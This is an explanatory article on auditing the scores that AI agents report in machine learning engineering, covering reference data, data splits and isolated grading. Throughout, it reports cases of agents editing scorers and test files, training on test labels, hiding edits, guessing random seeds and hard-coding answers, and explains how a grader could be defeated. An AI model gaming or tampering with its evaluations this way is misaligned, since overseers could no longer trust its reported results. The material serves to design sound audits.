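# Held-out reference evaluations for auditing the results that AI agents report in machine learning engineering

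## Why an agent's reported score needs a second measurement

Machine learning engineering is the work of building a model from a dataset to meet a goal. It includes preparing the data, choosing a method, writing and running the training code, and measuring how well the model predicts. AI agents now do much of this work by themselves. An agent here is a language model that repeatedly edits files and runs code until it submits a result. It submits the result with a reported score, such as the share of test examples that the trained model labels correctly.

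In a held-out reference evaluation, an auditor scores the agent's model again, using a scoring procedure that the agent could not change and data whose labels (the correct answers) it never saw. If this reference score is well below the reported score, the gap needs an explanation. Researchers checked models this way long before agents existed, but the check matters more now because an agent can often edit the program that computes its score and open the file that holds the labels, and because it can try many variants and keep the one that scores best.

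### The task loop

*Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical task from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. The agent must predict whether a Reddit comment breaks a given community rule. It starts with the task description, 2,029 labelled comments for training, and a file of unlabelled test comments, some of which involve rules that don't appear in the training file.

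The agent then writes a script that turns each comment into a few numbers, such as how closely the text resembles the rule, how closely it resembles known violations, and how many links it contains. The script fits a simple classifier to these numbers. To test the classifier, it sets one rule aside, trains on the others and scores the predictions for the rule it set aside. It repeats this for every rule and prints the average score. The score is AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen offending comment above a randomly chosen harmless one. The agent reads the average, changes something and runs the script again. At the end, it retrains on all the labelled comments and submits a file of predictions for the test comments.

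This loop of reading, writing, training, scoring, revising and submitting is much the same across tasks, but the location of the scoring script and the test labels varies a great deal. In the Reddit task, the test labels stay on Kaggle's server, but the agent wrote the code that produces the score it watches while it works. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) give their agents a workspace (the files and programs an agent can read or change during a task) that contains the training script, the evaluation script and the test data. In their least protected setting, the agent may rewrite the evaluation script, and the training code may read the test data. They point out that machine learning tasks often keep the scorer in the workspace as ordinary code. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) leave one labelled evaluation file in the workspace and keep a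 second one out of it.

At the strict end, *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) has the agent submit a file of predictions. While working, the agent can query a server to check whether the file is valid, but the server doesn't return a score. The agent still needs a score to guide its work, so it typically sets aside part of its training data and computes one on that.

### Training, validation and test data

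A model can do very well on the examples it learned from and badly on everything else, so engineers split their data into three sets. The model learns from the training data. Engineers use the validation data to choose between versions, such as different methods, settings, or lengths of training. Once they have chosen, they use the test data to estimate how the final version will do on examples that played no part in building it. This is an estimate of the generalization error, which *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, a set of course notes from the University of Edinburgh, defines as the expected loss on a random future example.

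Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, set out when a test score is a good estimate of it. Let $f$ be the model, $D$ the distribution that examples come from, and $L$ a loss, for instance 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The true performance is the population loss

$$L_D(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[L(f(x),y)],$$

which nobody can observe. What an engineer can compute is the average loss on a test set $S$ of $n$ examples,

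$$L_S(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f(x_i),y_i).$$

The second approximates the first well as long as $f$ does not depend on $S$. The $n$ losses are then independent draws with mean $L_D(f)$, so their average approaches $L_D(f)$ as $n$ grows. For an accuracy $a$, the standard error is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$, or about 0.013 for an accuracy of 0.90 on 500 examples.

The condition fails once $S$ has shaped $f$. An extreme case is a program that stores the 500 test answers and looks them up. It scores 1.00 on those examples, but the score carries no information about any others. A milder case is an engineer who honestly trains many models and keeps the one with the lowest test loss, which partly selects for luck on those examples. Roelofs and colleagues call the difference $L_D(f) - L_S(f)$ the adaptivity gap. Textbooks give the same warning about validation data. O'Reilly's *Using a hold-out test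 set* describes a validation score as biased once somebody has used it to pick settings, and recommends a separate set for a single use at the end.

If an agent scores itself against `test.csv` after every revision, that file serves as validation data despite its name. A neutral term for it is the visible set, which means the evaluation data on which the agent can get a score while it works.

### Four agents that report 0.90

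Suppose four agents work on the same classification task. Each agent's workspace holds a scoring script and 500 labelled test examples that the agent can see. An auditor keeps an untouched copy of the scoring script and 5,000 fresh labelled examples from the same source where the agents cannot reach them. All four agents report an accuracy of 0.90. These numbers are invented.

| What the agent did | Reported score | Clean code, same test data | Clean code, fresh data |
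|---|---|---|---|
| Worked honestly | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Edited the scorer | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Trained on the test labels | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Kept the best of many attempts | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The honest agent scores one point lower on fresh data. With 500 test examples, chance alone moves a score by about that much, so the drop needs no other explanation.

One agent's model labels 390 of the 500 test examples correctly, an accuracy of 0.78, but the agent edited the scoring script to print 0.90. This is evaluator tampering, and the auditor exposes it by running the original script on the same data.

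Rescoring does not catch the agent that trained on the test labels. Its model labels 450 of the 500 examples correctly because it was trained on the answers, so any correct scoring program will confirm the figure. This fault is called leakage, which means that information about the evaluation data reached the model during training. Leakage shows up only when the model is tested on examples it could not have learned from.

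An agent that keeps its best attempt may report an inflated score without breaking any rule. A model whose true accuracy is 0.86 will, by luck in which examples are drawn, score at least 0.90 on a set of 500 about once in 200 tries. An agent that trains 200 equally good variants whose errors are independent can therefore expect about one of them to score that high, and it submits that one. Real variants tend to make similar errors, so it would take more of them, but long searches are normal. The search program AIDE, which Chan and colleagues used in MLE-bench, could generate up to 500 candidate solutions in a run. The upward bias in a score chosen for being the highest is called a selection effect.

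The gap is the reported score minus the reference score, so a positive gap means the reported score is inflated. On fresh data the four gaps are 0.01, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.04. On the original data they are 0, 0.12, 0 and 0.

Reference code and a hidden reference set catch different faults. Reference code is a scoring program the agent cannot change, and it shows whether the model achieves the reported score on the data in question. A hidden reference set shows whether that performance carries over to new examples. The hidden set is no use if the agent's own script does the scoring, since that script could print 0.90 for any data. If the reference code is run only on the old data, a model that has memorised the answers will still score well.

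Rescoring the old data with clean code, as in the middle column, distinguishes the agent that edited the scorer from the agent that trained on the labels. These problems need different fixes, but running clean code only on fresh data would show the same gap of 0.12 for both, even though it would flag every inflated score in the table. Rescoring is also more precise for the problems it can detect, because two correct programs should agree almost exactly when they score the same predictions on the same labels, whereas a fresh sample always adds some chance variation.

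Atinafu and Cohen tested whether the two faults need separate protections. They wrote a scripted attacker that edits the evaluation script and also reads the test data during training. With no protection, both attacks succeeded in every episode. When the experimenters scored with clean external code, tampering stopped working but leakage still succeeded every time. When they instead blocked the training script from opening the test files, leakage stopped but tampering succeeded every time. Using both protections together stopped both attacks. Because the script always attacks, the experiment doesn't measure how often agents would do so unprompted, but it does show that each protection stops only one of the attacks. Their reference score is also an example of the third row of the table. It is computed with clean code on the original test split, so it could not by itself reveal that a model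 had trained on that split. Atinafu and Cohen detect leakage from logs of the files that the training script opened.

### From leaderboards to audits

Kaggle faced part of this problem with human contestants. According to Roelofs and colleagues, Kaggle releases the test examples without labels, and contestants submit predictions for every example. Each example belongs to either a public or a private portion, but contestants don't know which. The server scores every submission on both portions but shows only the public score during the competition. When the competition closes, Kaggle reveals the private scores, which decide the winners. The public leaderboard thus serves as a visible set whose labels stay secret, and the private leaderboard is a reference evaluation.

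The division protects the final ranking but not the public one. *The Ladder* (2015), a paper on reliable leaderboards, cites many forum posts in which Kaggle users reported public scores higher than their final ones. The public leaderboard also ranks each contestant by their highest public score, as *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) explains, which widens the gap.

The size of the inflation is less clear. In 2019 Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions and found little sign of overfitting; even among the top submissions, the effect was typically below one percentage point of accuracy. *Kaggle Chronicles* reports an average discrepancy of 5 to 10% between the two leaderboards and lists forecasting contests among those where public and private results diverged badly. These findings need not conflict, because scores can also differ when the public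 and private portions of the test set contain different kinds of data. Roelofs and colleagues found that this caused the largest difference among the contests scored by accuracy.

Small differences can still change which model wins. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) includes one entrant's own record, in which the submission with the best private score (0.860) had a public score of only 0.844, while another model scored 0.856 in public and 0.832 in private. Choosing by public score would have discarded the best model.

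The reassuring part of the Kaggle evidence does not easily apply to agents. Kaggle contestants could not edit the scoring program and did not have the test labels, so the competitions mostly tested for the fault in the table's last row. An agent with both in its workspace can raise its score more quickly by editing the program or using the labels.

The first large benchmarks of agents as machine learning engineers measured how good the agents were. Chan and colleagues built MLE-bench from 75 past Kaggle competitions. They scored each submission against labels the agent did not have and compared the result with the private leaderboard, because they had found that human submissions sometimes overfit the public one. The best agent of 2024 earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of competitions. In the same year METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, released RE-Bench, with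 seven research engineering environments and 71 eight-hour attempts at them by 61 human experts. With a total of two hours per environment, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts.

Chan and colleagues checked for rule-breaking by having a language model read the agents' logs and by comparing submitted code with published solutions. But they did not measure how accurately agents estimated the quality of their own work. Jin and colleagues report that by early 2026 the best system on MLE-bench earned medals in over 60% of competitions. They also report that the leaderboard has paused new submissions, partly over concerns that some systems had used information about the competitions they were supposed to solve.

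Several projects in 2026 studied whether reported scores can be trusted. Atinafu and Cohen recorded both a reported score and a trusted score for every run. Chen and colleagues had a simulated user press agents for a better score on labels that the agents could read. In their smallest experiment, that score reached 100% in every run while accuracy on hidden data stayed near 81%. This is a cruder version of the case in which an agent trained on the test labels.

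*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 26 long engineering tasks, six of them in machine learning. Where possible, the researchers used the same rule to score each agent's finished work on the cases it had been able to test against and on hidden ones. Scores on the provided cases were 18 points higher on average, on a scale where 0 is the starting solution and 100 is an estimate of what is attainable. Some of that difference is intended, since certain tasks have hidden cases of a new kind. But the agents did not foresee it, and when each model was asked to forecast its own hidden scores, the forecasts were 21 points too high. Only 1.3% of trials included attempts to cheat, so nearly all of the difference arose in work that broke no rule.

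## Choosing the data and labels to hold out

The size of a gap depends on what the auditor holds back as well as on what the agent did, as the new kinds of hidden case in OWE-Bench illustrate. An auditor has to decide how much to withhold, how to divide the data, and whether the reference set should resemble the data the agent can see. Each choice lets the audit detect some faults but makes it miss others.

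### What to withhold

MLE-bench (Chan et al.) uses the simplest arrangement, withholding only the labels. The agent receives the test inputs and submits a file with one prediction for each input.

However, an agent that has the test inputs can label them itself instead of training a model to do it. In the Reddit task, it could read the test comments and judge them, and the resulting file would look like the output of a trained classifier. Chan and colleagues forbid this, partly because the agent might recall labels from its own training data, but they can't tell from the hidden labels whether an agent obeyed. They need the logs for that, and these are hard to check automatically. Their checking program flagged 14.1% of the best agent's medal-winning submissions for breaking this rule, and human reviewers found that all of them were false alarms.

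The inputs can also reveal the labels. Chan and colleagues keep a public list of known faults in MLE-bench. In one contest, agents predict whether a request for free pizza on Reddit will succeed, but the data include a field for the giver's username, and a name in that field shows that the request succeeded. In three other contests, files supplied with the test inputs contain the labels or enough information for a perfect or nearly perfect score.

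If the auditor withholds the test inputs as well as the labels, the agent has to submit a program instead of predictions. This prevents the agent from labelling the test set by hand, but the program can still read an input field that leaks the label. When the agent's time runs out, Jin and colleagues rerun its chosen program from scratch on private test inputs that they add only for grading. This also exposes programs that work only on the files they were developed with. But the auditor has to pay for the computing time, and a crash caused by a missing software package can be mistaken for a bad model.

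An auditor can also withhold the conditions in which the model will work. One of Jin and colleagues' tasks is to forecast the hourly electricity production and consumption of Estonian customers with solar panels. During grading, an interface gives the program one day of data at a time, and the newest consumption figures and customer records are always two days old. One agent built a model that relied on averages ending two hours before each forecast and on customer records from the same day. The training file contained all of this, so the agent measured a mean absolute error of 29.24 on data it had set aside. During grading, the recent values were missing, the program filled them in with zeros, and the error rose to 234.15.

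No labels leaked, and the agent tested on data that the model had not learned from. The test was still misleading because every row of the training file contained information that would not be available in time when the model was used. In another run, Jin and colleagues gave the agent advice drawn from other competitions, and its model used only information at least two days old. The agent's own estimate of the error was slightly worse than in the first run, at 31.91, but the error in grading was lower, at 57.12, so the reported scores ranked the two models in the wrong order.

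### How to divide the data

Most reference sets come from splitting one dataset, usually at random. A random split works when the examples are unrelated, but it fails when they come in groups.

Suppose a hospital has five images from each of 1,000 patients and wants a model that detects a disease. An engineer puts 80% of the 5,000 images in the training set and 20% in the test set, at random. Each test image has four siblings, meaning other images of the same patient. Each sibling has a chance of about 0.2 of landing in the test set too, so the probability that at least one of them is in the training set is

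$$1 - 0.2^4 = 0.9984.$$

Of the 1,000 test images, only one or two will show a patient the model has never seen.

Now suppose that half the patients have the disease and that all five images of a patient carry the same label. A model could learn to recognise patients, perhaps from the shape of their ribs, and copy the label from another image of the same patient. If it recognises every patient it has seen and guesses for the rest, its expected test accuracy is 0.9984 + 0.0016/2, or 99.9%, but on new patients it would be right only half the time. A larger test set hardly helps, because even with a 50/50 split, 94% of test images have another image of the same patient in the training set.

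Splitting by patient removes the problem. The engineer puts all the images of 800 patients in the training set and all the images of the other 200 in the test set. The two sets are as large as before, but no patient appears in both, so the model that recognises patients now scores 50%.

The random split inflates the model's score and also keeps an audit from detecting the inflation. If the visible set and the reference set both come from the same random division, the model scores 99.9% on both and the gap is zero. The reference evaluation will then confirm the score of a useless model, even if the labels are secret and nobody has tampered with the scoring code.

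In a contest on lung disease, Chan and colleagues hold out 10% of the 176 patients, so that no patient is in both the training and test sets. They missed a similar overlap in a contest on recognising spoken words. According to their list of known faults, some speakers are in both sets, so a model may score well partly because it was trained on their voices.

Splitting by patient may not be enough if all the patients went to the same hospital. The model may depend on a mark that the hospital's scanner leaves on every image from a certain ward, and only images from another hospital would reveal this. As a rule, the auditor should hold out whole units of whatever will be new when the model is in use, such as patients, hospitals or speakers. The agent in the Reddit task held out one rule at a time because the real test comments involved new rules. However, 1,000 images of 200 patients carry less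 information than images of 1,000 different people, which affects how large the reference set must be.

Forecasts need a split by time. If test days are scattered among training days, a model can estimate Tuesday's sales from Monday's and Wednesday's, though Wednesday's wouldn't be known when a real forecast was made. For a contest on predicting fashion purchases, Chan and colleagues therefore hold out the last seven days of the original training period. This exposes a model that depends on information from the future. But a gap between the reported score and the score on one held-out week may also come from unusual shopping that week rather than a mistake by the agent. A split by time also usually leaves the same customers on both sides, which suits a shop whose customers return but doesn't test how well the model predicts purchases by new customers.

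### How MLE-bench rebuilds its test sets

Kaggle often keeps its test labels secret even after a contest ends, so Chan and colleagues had to make their own reference sets for most of MLE-bench. They usually set aside 10% of the public training data as a new test set and give the agent the rest. They also write their own version of the contest's scoring code. To award a medal, they look up where the agent's score would have placed on the contest's private leaderboard. In a contest with more than 1,000 teams, a bronze medal requires a place in the top 10%.

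The people on that leaderboard were scored on different test examples, so the comparison is only approximate. Chan and colleagues checked it by scoring the contest's example submission on both the old and new test sets to see whether the results were similar. Example submissions often contain only placeholder predictions, and then the scores depend more on the mix of labels than on how hard the examples are. Chan and colleagues also report that gold-medal submissions gave results consistent with the leaderboard, which is better evidence.

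The approximation has several drawbacks. Agents train on less data than the human contestants had, usually a tenth less. But a contest on kidney images had only eight training images, and three of them became the new test set, so its scores depend heavily on chance. Chance also matters in three contests where the top score barely exceeds the median, because a slightly easier test set could turn an ordinary result into a medal. Chan and colleagues also accepted only contests whose original training and test data came from the same distribution, because otherwise part of the training data couldn't stand in for the real test. MLE-bench therefore contains few contests in which the main difficulty is that the test data differ from the training data.

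Most of these drawbacks affect the comparison with humans. They matter less to an auditor who only wants to know whether an agent's reported score is accurate, since a new sample of the same kind of data is enough for that. The leaks are more serious because they corrupt the reference score. Since April 2025, the MLE-bench leaderboard has marked entries whose developers say their agent uses leaked test labels. The two highest entries, which won medals in 77.8% and 62.7% of contests, are both marked. The best unmarked entry won medals in 61.3%. Chan and colleagues have postponed the repairs to a second version so that the existing results remain comparable.

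### Similar data or different data

When the reference set closely resembles the visible set, a gap usually comes from a faulty scorer, leakage, selection or chance. But any shortcut that works on the visible set, such as relying on a mark left by the scanner, will also work on the reference set. A reference set that differs from the visible set can expose the shortcut, and the BaitBench experiment plants shortcuts to study this. However, different data may also be harder, in which case even an honest agent with a sound model will show a gap.

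Where possible, an auditor should hold out data both from the source the agent used and from a different one. If an agent reports a score of 0.90 and its model scores 0.89 on hidden images from the same hospital but 0.70 on images from another, the change of hospital is a likely explanation for the drop and leakage an unlikely one. A score of 0.70 on both would suggest a problem other than the change of hospital.

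Scores from human-made methods can help to correct for differences in difficulty between settings. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) gives agents 140 tasks that each ask for a better version of one part of a machine learning system, such as a training objective. It tests every submission in at least three settings, which may be different datasets, environments or model sizes. In each setting, the worst of several established human methods scores 0 and the best scores 0.5, so a setting that is hard for everybody doesn't automatically produce low scores. The benchmark combines the settings with a geometric mean so that good scores in some can't make up for a failure in another. A method with scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.05 gets 0.26, compared with 0.42 under an ordinary average.

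In each task, Lyu and colleagues marked one setting as out-of-distribution, meaning that it differs in kind from the others. They then compared the agents' first proposals with their final submissions, allowing at most three tests in between. For most models, and especially the stronger ones, the difference between the ordinary settings and the out-of-distribution setting shrank. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the improvements carried over to new conditions. This conclusion depends on whether the agents could see their scores for the out-of-distribution setting, because an agent with those scores can improve on that setting directly.

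In a separate experiment, they did hide one of a task's three settings while running two much more intensive searches. One search repeatedly altered and selected from a population of candidate programs, and the other kept training the language model on the results of its attempts. In both, the visible scores held steady or rose while the hidden scores fell. The experiment covers only a few tasks, and it changed the intensity of the search as well as what was visible. Still, it is the better guide for an audit because the search could not use the score that fell.

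Hidden tests can also combine familiar things in new ways. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, May 2026) does this for ordinary software. Its 30 tasks range from a program that reads a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). The agent receives a written specification and visible tests that check one feature at a time. The hidden tests combine those features. For a database, separate visible tests check joining two tables, grouping the rows and filtering the groups, and a hidden test checks all three in one query. The specification requires these combinations, and for every task a reference program passes both sets of tests.

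Nearly all agents scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but their hidden scores varied widely. With Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gap between visible and hidden scores was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points under each of three search methods. The gap was larger for larger tasks. In Zhao and colleagues' headline figure, it grows by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size. Their detailed results put the growth at about 27 points and apply it to the 90th percentile, the gap that only one run in ten exceeds, so it describes bad cases better than typical ones. Code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the gap ($R^2 = 0.21$).

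In one of the worst cases, an agent that was supposed to write a compiler precomputed the correct outputs for the visible test programs and stored them in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search program discarded it because the table had a higher visible score.

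Zhao and colleagues use the term "reward hacking" too broadly when they apply it to every positive gap. The term usually means raising a measured score without achieving the goal behind it. When they inspected the programs, deliberate exploits were rare, and features that worked separately but failed together were much more common. In one database, the visible score was 100% and the hidden score 35% because the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. An auditor would want to know about this defect, but it isn't evidence that the agent tried to deceive anyone.

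SpecBench also tested a C compiler that Claude had written under human supervision and that nobody had tuned to the benchmark. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Almost all the hidden-test failures were on invalid programs, which a compiler should reject. The hidden tests included 61 such programs, while the visible tests included none. So a gap of 14.5 points can appear simply because the two sets test different things. But agents that worked from the visible tests had a median gap of 55 points on the same task, which this difference doesn't fully explain.

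Showing the agent some combined tests to narrow the gap had mixed results. On one database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, but there were only 11 hidden tests, so each was worth about 9 points. The gap grew by 25 points for the C compiler and hardly changed for several other tasks.

### Where the reference data come from

After choosing a design, an auditor needs examples that the agent hasn't seen. The four main sources differ in cost and secrecy.

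| Source | Cost | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Freshly collected | High: new examples and labels each time | Strong until the data become public |
| Privately kept | One large payment, then storage and access control | Strong, but every score the auditor returns reveals a little |
| Synthetic | Low once someone has written the generator | Depends on hiding the generator's settings and output |
| Public | Almost none | Weak: the agent or its underlying model may know the answers |

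Public data let anyone repeat the evaluation, and PostTrainBench uses public test sets to grade language models that agents have trained. But the language model that runs the agent may have memorized a public file, even if that file is kept out of the workspace. Chan and colleagues found that GPT-4's base model, given the first few rows of a well-known Kaggle dataset about Titanic passengers, could reproduce the next several.

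Chan and colleagues looked for signs that memories of the contests had raised scores in MLE-bench. GPT-4o did no better in contests whose web pages it seemed very familiar with. When they rewrote the task descriptions to make the contests harder to recognise, its medal rate barely changed, from 8.5% to 8.4%. These results are reassuring about one model from 2024, but Chan and colleagues say they guarantee nothing about later models.

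Related public material can also leak solutions. Jin and colleagues point to two editions of a Kaggle contest on olympiad mathematics. If an auditor blocked all pages about the first edition by name, an agent could still reach pages about the second, where one of the gold-medal programs reuses code from the first edition's winner.

Some coding benchmarks use only problems published after the language model's training data end, so that the model won't have seen them in training. Chan and colleagues suggest adding new Kaggle contests to MLE-bench for the same reason. Fresh data help only for a while because each new model has a later cutoff, so the auditor has to keep collecting. Labels are often the main expense, particularly if doctors or other specialists must supply them. Keeping the set private lets the auditor reuse it and spread that expense over many audits, but outsiders can't check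 it for mistakes.

Synthetic data can be made with labels already attached, so nobody has to add them by hand. For an MLE-bench contest in which the task is to restore a missing word, Chan and colleagues delete a random word from each sentence and keep it as the answer. They can make as many examples as they like this way. However, the sentences come from public data, so a model that has memorised them could fill the blanks without having learned the task. Generating examples from scratch avoids this problem, but it tests the model only on the kinds of variation that the generator's designer thought to include.

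## Keeping the reference evaluation out of the agent's reach

Even a carefully chosen reference set is useless if the agent can read its labels or change the scoring program. Both are easy when the scoring program runs on the agent's machine. An auditor therefore scores the model on a different machine after the agent has stopped, and copies over as little of the agent's work as possible.

### From submission to score

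Suppose an agent has spent eight hours on an image classifier. Its workspace holds the trained model, a program that runs it, abandoned drafts, an edited scoring script and several software packages the agent installed. The auditor wants a reference score for the classifier.

The auditor first freezes the submission so that nothing can change it, including any program the agent left running. In OWE-Bench, the engineering benchmark from November 2026, every submission is a fixed version of the agent's files, and Cole and colleagues grade the last submission. Freezing also settles which model the reported score should describe. If an agent reports the score of its third model but submits its fifth, the reported and reference scores may differ even though both are correct.

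The auditor then copies out only the files designated in advance as the deliverable. In *AutoformBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can write advanced mathematics in the proof-checking language Lean, the grading program makes a new workspace from a trusted copy of the task and overwrites exactly two paths in it, one file and one folder, with the agent's work. Any other edit the agent made, such as a change to the list of permitted axioms, stays in the old workspace. Naming the files to keep is safer than naming the files to reject, because the auditor doesn't have to foresee every file that an agent might change.

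The copied files go to a clean machine, usually a container, which is an isolated environment with its own files and programs. The auditor supplies all its other software because a scoring script relies on code outside itself. If the script calls a library function to compute accuracy, an agent could alter the library and leave the script untouched.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found similar attempts when it searched its evaluation logs for cheating in 2025. On a benchmark of software repairs, OpenAI's o3 tried to make the tests load a newer installed version of the code it was supposed to fix. One method was to add a file that changes how Python starts up. None of these attempts worked. In OWE-Bench, packages that the agent installs do not carry over to the grading machine.

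Grading from a clean start also exposes honest mistakes. In *FDE-Bench* (2026), agents configure the environments in which software runs. The grading program shuts down the agent's live environment, places the declared files on top of untouched originals and rebuilds everything from them. A service that the agent started by hand gets no credit because no submitted file would start it again. A classifier that depends on a package the agent downloaded would also fail if the grading machine lacked that package, so the auditor should tell the agent at the outset which packages the machine has.

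The grading machine rarely needs a network connection. In *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026), the grading container holds little more than Python and a testing tool. It has no network, can read only the copied files and stops after 180 seconds. Without a network, a submitted program cannot look up answers, get them from a larger model or send the hidden inputs elsewhere, which would spoil those inputs for later audits.

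The auditor loads the scoring code and the reference data only at this point. The scoring code must be a fresh copy because the agent may have edited any copy it could reach. In CAISI's logs, five models edited test files in the software repair tasks, for example to change the expected outputs or skip failing tests. They gained nothing because the scoring system restores the test files before grading.

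The auditor should also test the grading procedure. Cole and colleagues check that a missing or invalid submission gets the lowest possible score and that the unchanged starting solution gets its expected score. For a classifier, the auditor could similarly submit random labels, which should score at chance, and a model whose accuracy is already known. Cole and colleagues also told agents to get the highest score they could without doing the engineering work, and in some trials let them read the source code of the verifier, the isolated program that does the grading. A protection that holds up in those trials does not depend on keeping the code secret.

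In the 2,912 trials behind the published results, no attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score. In one trial, Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, edited the program that collects an agent's changes to hide edits outside the permitted files. It later undid the change, which the verifier would have ignored anyway because it uses its own copy of the source files.

Isolation alone does not prevent an agent from trying to recreate the hidden answers. Computers generate random data from a starting number called a seed, and anyone with the same program and seed can generate the same data. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol tried one seed after another to recreate the answers, but failed. It might have succeeded if the seed had been a small number such as 42, so an auditor who generates reference data should pick a long random seed.

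Isolation also does not prevent tricks inside the submitted file. One OWE-Bench task asks for a program that turns unfamiliar engineering drawings into three-dimensional models. In ten trials, the agent submitted a program that returned models copied from the public examples. The verifier correctly ran these programs, and six of them earned some reward. Cole and colleagues found these submissions by reviewing the logs and set their scores to zero.

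### Predictions or a program

Grading is simplest when the agent submits a file of predictions. The scorer compares the predicted labels with the true ones and doesn't run any of the agent's code. But the agent has the test inputs and could label them by hand.

Asking for a program removes that risk, but the auditor then has to run the agent's code. In *WildRoadBench* (2026), where agents build models that find road damage in aerial photographs, a grading process keeps the hidden images and their labels in its own memory, so the labels never enter the agent's workspace. The process runs the agent's prediction code on the images and returns a single score. However, the agent's code runs in the process that holds the labels, so in principle it could search the memory for them or replace the function that computes the score.

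Running the agent's program and scoring its predictions on separate machines removes this weakness. The auditor runs the program on a machine that has the inputs but no labels, and the program writes its predictions to a file. A second machine, which has the labels and never runs the agent's code, scores the file.

*Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) describes SplitBench, a benchmark in which the agent works in one environment, the tests run in another, and neither contains the expected answers. In one task, the agent modifies an interpreter, a program that runs code written in a particular language. The test environment gives the modified interpreter short expressions to evaluate and sends the results to a third component, the Oracle. Only the Oracle holds the expected answers, and it decides whether the agent passed. It treats the results as untrustworthy because the agent's code ran in the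 test environment.

When the agent's result is a trained model, the auditor can sometimes avoid running any of the agent's code. One OWE-Bench task is to make Qwen3-8B, an open language model, better at chess puzzles. The agent sends training data to a service, which trains the model and privately stores each version, so the agent never handles the model itself. When the agent picks a version, the service seals it by recording hashes of its files. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file produces a different one.

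After the agent's machine has shut down, an offline verifier checks the sealed files and tests the model on 1,000 private puzzles, under two random seeds. The agent cannot substitute a stronger chess model because it can pass only training data and a reference to the sealed version across the boundary. This also means the agent can improve the model only in ways that the training service supports. If a task lets the agent choose the type of model and how to prepare the inputs, the auditor will usually have to run the agent's program.

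### What the agent learns from the result

After scoring a submission, the auditor must decide whether to show the agent the score. If the agent sees the score and can submit again, the reference set becomes a visible set, even if the labels stay on another machine.

An exact score can even reveal the labels. Suppose the labels are yes or no and the auditor returns the exact accuracy on 5,000 examples. The agent submits a file, changes the prediction for one example and submits again. The accuracy rises or falls by

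$$\frac{1}{5000} = 0.0002,$$

and the direction tells the agent the correct label for that example. After 5,001 submissions it knows all 5,000 labels. Rounding the score to two decimal places usually hides a change in one prediction, but the agent can still submit many models and keep the best, which brings back the selection effect.

The safest choice is to return no score until the run is over. In SplitBench, the agent gets no feedback from the evaluation. MLE-bench's server is nearly as strict. It reports only whether a file is valid, which keeps an agent from failing over a misplaced column. Error messages can also reveal part of the hidden data, for example by printing the row on which a program crashed. Even a score returned after the run can leak information about the hidden data if the agent's developers use it to adjust the agent and then request another audit on the same data.

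### Testing one protection at a time

Benchmarks that use every protection at once don't show how much each one contributes. RewardHackingAgents (Atinafu and Cohen, March 2026) turns two protections on and off, the clean scoring code and the blocked test files. Atinafu and Cohen tried both against their scripted attacker.

The benchmark has three tasks, in which agents work on a model that predicts credit risk from a table, one that classifies small photographs, and one that judges whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative opinion. Each attempt, or episode, starts with a new copy of the task's files. The agent proposes edits, and a control program applies them, runs the training and evaluation scripts and records what happened.

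Besides the scripted attacker, Atinafu and Cohen test two other kinds of behaviour. A do-nothing agent proposes no edits, so any alarm it sets off is false. Two "natural" agents are told to improve the score, with no suggestion that they should edit the scorer or look at the test data. The agents use two small open language models, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and Qwen1.5 (7 billion). Each combination of model and access regime has 120 scripted episodes, 120 do-nothing episodes and 240 natural ones.

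The control program gathers three kinds of evidence. It compares the hash of the evaluation script with that of the original, which detects changes but doesn't prevent them. It logs each file that the scripts open, along with the name of the script and a tag marking the file as training, validation, test or leaked data. It also compares the reported score with the reference score.

Each episode then gets one of five labels: no compromise, evaluator tampering, leakage, an attempt that the rules blocked, or inconclusive. An episode is inconclusive if the two scores disagree but neither the hash nor the log shows why.

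The table shows how often the scripted attacks succeeded with each language model. The results were the same for both:

| Access regime | Tampering succeeded | Leakage succeeded | Could the scores differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 120 of 120 | 120 of 120 | Yes |
| Clean scoring code only | 0 of 120 | 120 of 120 | No |
| Test files blocked only | 120 of 120 | 0 of 120 | Yes |
| Both protections | 0 of 120 | 0 of 120 | No |

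Atinafu and Cohen give a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 3% for the attacker's success rate under both protections. The interval covers only repetitions of the same script, so a different attack could still succeed.

The regime with clean scoring code only is the most important for an auditor, because the gap there was zero even though the attacker read the test data every time. The gap was zero partly by construction, since Atinafu and Cohen also record the clean scorer's result as the reported score when that scorer is in use. But running a clean copy of the scoring script separately would not have revealed the leak either, because it would use the same test data.

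The do-nothing agent shows why the inconclusive label is useful. With no protection, the two scores disagreed in 7 of 120 episodes with TinyLlama and 4 of 120 with Qwen. An auditor who treated every mismatch as tampering would have wrongly accused the agent in about 6% and 3% of episodes, respectively, whereas with the label there were no false accusations.

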